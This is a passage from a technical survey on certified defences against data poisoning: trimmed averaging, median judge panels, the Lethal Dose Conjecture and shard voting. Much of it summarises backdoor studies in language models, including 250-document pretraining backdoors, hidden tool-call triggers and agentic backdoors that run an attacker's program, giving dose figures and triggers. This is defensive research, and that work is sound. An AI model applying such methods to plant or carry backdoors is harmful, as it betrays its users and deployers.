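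When no scores were false, using the geometric median instead of the average raised the error by at most 6.4%, typically by about 1%. The average did slightly better when the false scores were only noisy versions of the true ones.

Judges sometimes fail even without an attack. The software could not extract scores from 0.6% of the judges' replies on HelpSteer 2, or from 33% of the smallest judge's replies on a multilingual benchmark. It records these failures as zeros, but a system could leave them out instead.

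### Trimming distances

Trimming can also protect a model that learns new classes from a few labelled examples. Here the corrupted inputs are the examples, and the defender trusts the model. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use CLIP, a model that gives pictures and captions similar embeddings when they match. Their method, LeFCert, classifies a photograph in four steps:

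1. Measure the distance from its embedding to that of every labelled example.
2. In each class, discard the M largest and M smallest distances and average the rest.
3. Combine this average with the distance to the embedding of the class's name.
4. Return the class with the smallest result.

Suppose the distances to five cat photographs are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the distances to five dog photographs are 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With M = 1, and ignoring the class names, the trimmed averages are 0.33 for cats and 0.73 for dogs. An attacker who replaces the closest cat photograph with a very distant one raises the cat average to 0.40. Replacing the furthest dog photograph with a copy of the test image lowers the dog average to 0.67. The cat average is still lower in both cases, so the answer is certified against any one altered example. Two very distant photographs among the cats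 could change the answer, because trimming would remove only one.

The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same if an attacker alters up to T examples or their labels, provided that each class keeps the same number of examples. On Tiered-ImageNet, a set of photographs, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 92% against three altered examples. FCert, an earlier method that also trims distances but ignores the class names, reached 70%.

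The class names help partly because the attacker cannot change them, so giving them more weight reduces the influence of any poisoned example. A classifier that used only the names would be immune to this attack, though it might be less accurate. Lai and colleagues also tested a model that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, but none of their tests involved generated text.

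### When honest models make the same mistake

A robust combination of several models works only if most of them are close to the truth. Even without an attack, this condition can fail if the models share a bias.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) has five language models score medical answers from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as false information and breaches of privacy. The system takes the median score for each kind and flags the answer as critical if any median is at least 0.4. The paper claims that this tolerates one or two unreliable models. A median of five scores reaches 0.4 only if at least three models give 0.4 or more, so the verdict on each kind of harm is a majority vote.

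Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.8 for false information because it recommends a dose that doctors once considered safe but now know to be dangerous. Two judges give it 0.8 and 0.9. The other three, which were trained mostly on older texts, give it 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The system does not flag the answer because the median is 0.3, though it would have done so using the mean, which is 0.46.

Three of the five judges count as corrupted under the guarantee, even though nobody attacked any of them. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which group is right. If only two judges had shared the mistake, an attacker could have outvoted the others by corrupting just one more.

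Ministral-14B, one of the five judges in *No-Harm-Jury*, also wrote the answers, so it may fail to detect its own errors.

Some biases differ between judges, and a median handles these well because a single judge that scores too high or too low has little influence on it. For example, Gemma3-27B's scores for social harm averaged about twice the panel's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false information averaged 0.4 times the panel's mean.

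Acharya and colleagues measured how often their 13 judges were wrong together. For each answer, they recorded whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores. On two benchmarks and at three distances, the correlation between two judges' records averaged between 0.45 and 0.53.

At the largest distance, judges missed roughly 10% of the time. If every judge had this error rate and their errors were independent, two judges would both miss on 1% of answers. With the correlation of 0.47 measured on HelpSteer 2, they would both miss on about 5%, so when one judge missed, the other would miss too about half the time.

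Correlated errors make a panel of judges much less useful. If five judges each miss 10% of the time independently, a majority miss on 0.9% of answers. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a simple model of correlated errors, a correlation of 0.47 raises this to about 8%, hardly better than a single judge.

These figures could overstate the problem, because when two judges are both wrong, one might score too high and the other too low, and the median could still be about right. The figures can also leave out shared mistakes. The reference scores for one of the benchmarks, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4, so any bias that the judges share with GPT-4 counts as correct.

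Adding more judges with the same correlation helps little. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of γ, averaging any number of judges is at most as precise as averaging 1/γ independent ones, or two when γ is 0.5. In the experiments, the error fell as panels grew to three judges, then levelled off.

Acharya and colleagues also report correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' scores, but these are weaker evidence of shared mistakes. Even perfect judges' scores would correlate, because all of them would give better answers higher scores.

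Judges can give different scores even when their scores are highly correlated. If one judge always scores two points higher than another, their scores are perfectly correlated but never equal. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study that found almost no agreement between language models on absolute scores, 0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

A defender who knows the correct scores for some answers can measure which judges tend to make the same mistakes. Judges that almost always make the same mistakes could then share a single vote, just as all the examples from one supplier can go into a single shard.

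## How do certified limits compare with what attackers need?

Attackers can succeed with a number of poisoned documents that is still too large for a vote to certify against with a practical number of models. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in ordinary language models of every size they tested. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents by plain voting, a defender needs at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text. A vote often withstands more poison than its certificate guarantees, so using fewer models may still help, but without a proof.

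### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A vote tolerates more poison when each model can learn from fewer examples. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that a similar limit applies to every defence. If even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. With a million training examples, the limit would be on the order of 1,000 poisoned examples for a task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, and on the order of ten for a task that takes 100,000.

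The formal version of the conjecture applies to one input at a time. The number n is the fewest clean examples from which some learner can give that input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. The conjecture is that this attacker can make any learner no better than random guessing on that input with, on average, on the order of N/n changes. This excludes learners that ignore their data, such as a program that always answers "cat", because poisoning can't affect them.

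Intuitively, if one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner then cannot count on finding a clean sample large enough to learn from.

Wang and colleagues give proofs for three kinds of task. In one, the learner can already tell different kinds of object apart and only has to learn their names. Suppose there are 100 kinds, each making up 1% of the data. The learner needs about 100 examples before it is likely to see a given kind. An attacker can pick one of the 100 names at random and swap it with that kind's correct name throughout the training set, which alters about 2% of the examples. A learner with no prior preference among names then has only a 1% chance of giving the correct name.

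Another task has m unrelated inputs, so the learner can't infer the label of one from the labels of the others. The learner needs on the order of m examples to see a particular input, and the attacker only has to alter the copies of that input, about 1/m of the data.

In the last task, each of k classes is normally distributed around an unknown centre, and the right label is the class with the nearest centre. The attacker moves the data of the second-nearest class towards the input, which is easier when the two nearest centres are almost equally close. With ten classes and ignoring constants, if the nearest centre is closer than the next by two standard deviations, the learner needs at least 15 examples and the attacker has to poison 7% of the data. If it is closer by only 0.1 standard deviations, the learner needs at least 250 examples and the attacker has to poison 0.4%.

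A more general argument resembles the one for the limits on robust estimates of a mean. Suppose two possible data distributions require different answers but differ in only 1% of draws. A learner needs on the order of 100 or more examples to tell them apart, because a smaller sample will probably include none of the draws that differ. An attacker can make one distribution look like the other by altering about 1% of the data.

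This argument gives only a lower limit on n, and the true n can be much larger. Suppose many people label the same blurred photograph, each answering "cat" with probability 51% and "dog" with probability 49%. It takes about 4,100 labels for the majority to be right 90% of the time, so with a million labels, N/n is about 240. But the honest labels split roughly 510,000 to 490,000, so an attacker has to flip about 10,000 to reverse the majority. The discrepancy grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so the conjecture cannot hold as stated for very noisy labels. The proof for normally distributed classes has the same gap, because it also gives only a lower limit on n.

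The conjecture may also exaggerate the danger from attacks that aim to make a model worse overall. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that an attacker may be unable to change every answer with a single poisoned data set.

### Why voting would be close to optimal

Suppose a defender splits N examples into N/n shards of n examples each. If the right label leads by half of the votes, the certified radius is a quarter of N/n. If the conjecture is true and the base models use the most data-efficient learner, no defence can improve on this radius by more than a constant factor. The same applies to Finite Aggregation.

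Voting also does well in the blurred-photograph example if the defender uses very small shards. With a million shards of one label each, the lead is about 20,000 votes and the certified radius is about 10,000. The noisy labels are therefore a problem for the conjectured limit rather than for voting.

A defender can therefore look for models that learn more from limited data instead of better voting rules. Wang and colleagues trained the base models on automatically distorted copies of the images. The models needed about half as many images for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as many on traffic signs. This allowed more shards, which roughly doubled the attack size tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy.

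It also follows that a defence much stronger than voting must use a more data-efficient learner. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had tolerated far more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation in tests where low accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour rule for its base models, Deep Partition Aggregation became about as robust as those classifiers.

### The 250-document study

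Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published their study in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination of model size and data set size with three poison levels and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

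Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor appeared after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

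One likely reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no examples of what should follow the trigger.

Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. In a smaller experiment, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. This attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

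These results do not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished product, because the pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers tested this only on smaller models, however. The number of documents is also an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort. Anthropic points out that the main difficulty is getting material into the training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

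### What later experiments found

Fine-tuning experiments in 2026 gave conflicting results on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that triggers hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, across 161 runs. No model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, even when they made up 49% of the data, but attacks often succeeded from about 1,000. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poisoned examples to make models reveal their training data. One hundred poisoned examples were about as effective in a data set of 10,000 examples as in one of 2,500.

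*Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, found that the share of poisoned examples, rather than their number, determined the effect of an attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject more often. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that both the number and the proportion of poisoned examples can matter. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, its attack on Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples. At that minimum, adding clean examples weakened the attack once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the attack still worked when there were 400,000 clean ones. The minimum also seemed to depend on the batch size, which an outside attacker may not know.

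More complex behaviour appears to need much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program. In one 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents made the agent issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as much poison, this rose to 20%.

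Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this one survived clean post-training. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", poisoning 0.1% of the text produced a 92.7% success rate by the same measure in the 4-billion-parameter agents. Larger models were more vulnerable. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether more clean data would have diluted the attack.

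Other effects fade more in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) placed comments favouring one thing over another in simulated public discussions. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) partly explains why a small share of poison can be enough. It analyses a classifier with a single artificial neuron. When an attacker poisons a hundredth as much of the data, the trigger must be ten times as strong if the classifier's internal features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if they can adapt to the data. This does not show that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough as the dataset grows, because the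 trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned share shrinks.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Under the conjecture, the amount of poison a defender can tolerate may grow in proportion to the training set. In the 250-document study, the amount an attacker needed hardly grew with the training set. Both can be true because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, while the study measured ordinary training with no defence. Similarly, a false number can ruin the mean of a list but not its median.

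Extra data makes a vote more robust only if the defender uses it to add shards. If each shard needs a fixed number of examples to learn the task, ten times as much data allows ten times as many shards. The vote then tolerates ten times as many poisoned examples, which is the same share of the data as before. But developers usually use extra text to train a larger model. If they make each shard larger instead of adding shards, the certificate covers the same number of poisoned examples, which is a smaller share of the data. Ordinary training is the extreme case, with a single shard and no certificate.

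### The cost of splitting pretraining data

Each inserted document can reduce the winner's lead by two votes, so withstanding 250 insertions requires a lead of 500. That takes at least 500 shards, even if every model agrees and the winner wins ties. The table shows the effect of splitting the study's largest data set, which has 260 billion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Shards | Most insertions a vote can certify | Tokens per shard | Parameters per model |
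|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| 20 | 10 | 13 billion | 650 million |
| 100 | 50 | 2.6 billion | 130 million |
| 500 | 250 | 520 million | 26 million |

A model with 26 million parameters is 23 times smaller than the smallest in the study. In practice the models would not all agree. If 60% of them chose the winning token and 20% the runner-up, the defender would need 1,250 shards, each with enough text to train a model of about 10 million parameters. If the attacker could replace 250 documents instead of inserting them, the defender would need twice as many shards in each case.

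The main obstacle is data, not computation. The 500 small models have 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all takes roughly as much computation as running one 13-billion-parameter model. Training them takes only about a five-hundredth of the computation needed to train that one model, because each small model reads only its own shard. At twenty tokens per parameter, the defender would need 6 trillion tokens to train 500 models of 600 million parameters, and 130 trillion to train 500 models of 13 billion. That ratio is not a strict requirement, and a defender could train somewhat larger models by repeating the text in each shard, but each model would still learn from only 520 million tokens of distinct text.

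Accuracy can fall quickly as more models vote. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small photographs from 1,000 classes. One model trained on all of them was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a vote among three models and 18.3% for a vote among 16. Even the vote among 16 could certify at most eight changes.

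They also made the base models smaller by dividing the width of each layer by the square root of the number of shards. Computation grows with the square of the width, so this largely offsets the extra computation from running more models. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours, against 5.3 for the single large model, although predictions were still several times slower. Shrinking the models caused little of the loss in accuracy. With four shards, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, but a single model of the same reduced width, trained on all the images, lost only two points.

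Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. When the classifier could make 100 guesses per image, accuracy fell from 97.0% with one model to 83.2% with 16. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many shards a defender can use by dividing the size of the data set by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy, which is the N/n of the conjecture. A defender can estimate this ratio with little compute by training one model on a small part of the data.

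### If only the fine-tuning data are split

A pretrained model needs far fewer examples to learn a new task, so n is much smaller. This is why Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling vote could use 500 shards of only 100 examples each and reach a median certified radius of 249. This resembles the task in which the learner already recognises the objects and only has to learn their names.

The defender then has to trust the pretraining data, because all 500 copies would share any backdoor in the original model. Pretraining only on carefully checked sources would reduce this risk, but would leave less text to learn from.

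Even a large certified limit may be lower than the number of poisoned examples a particular attack needs against ordinary fine-tuning. The backdoor in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned examples without any defence, three times the 249 changes that the tool-calling vote typically certified. The tasks differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But the certificate covers every possible attack, including ones that need fewer examples. The extraction attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, for example, often worked about as well with 50 poisoned examples as with 100.

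### Do certificates understate real robustness?

One poisoned example is rarely enough to control a model. Wang and Feizi tested this by adding a black patch, either a 16-by-16 square or a single pixel, to random training images and labelling them all as the same class. The table shows how often the patch made the classifier choose that class.

| Models | Most changes a vote can certify | Square, 32 poisoned images | Square, 128 | Pixel, 1,281 | Pixel, 3,843 |
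|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.3% | 95.0% | 67.4% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 56.9% | 92.2% | 4.5% | 66.9% |
| 9 | 4 | 50.6% | 88.7% | 1.0% | 16.9% |
| 16 | 8 | 22.5% | 83.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

When the attacker used a single pixel, 16 models withstood thousands of poisoned images, hundreds of times more than any certificate could cover. When the attacker used a square, 128 poisoned images defeated the models most of the time, and 32 sometimes did. The certificate is therefore much closer to the real limit for a strong attack than for a weak one. The attacker poisoned images at random in both cases. An attacker who could choose which shards to poison would need to corrupt only enough models to win the vote.

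Wang and Feizi attribute the extra robustness to what they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data leaves each shard with about the same share of poison as the whole data set, but fewer poisoned examples. This weakens any attack that becomes less effective when the training set shrinks and the poisoned share stays the same.

The 250-document study suggests that some language model backdoors behave this way. Suppose a defender splits 260 billion tokens into five shards, each enough for a model with 2.6 billion parameters. If an attacker inserts 250 documents and a hash spreads them evenly, each shard receives about 50, and even 100 were too few in the study. An attacker who could choose which shards to poison might need 250 documents in each of three shards, or 750 in total, to make a majority give the same harmful output. The certificate would cover at most two inserted documents.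 Souly and colleagues did not test a vote, so this is an extrapolation, and another attack might need far fewer documents.

Splitting the data would probably not add this kind of protection against the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, and every shard would have roughly the same share as the full data set.
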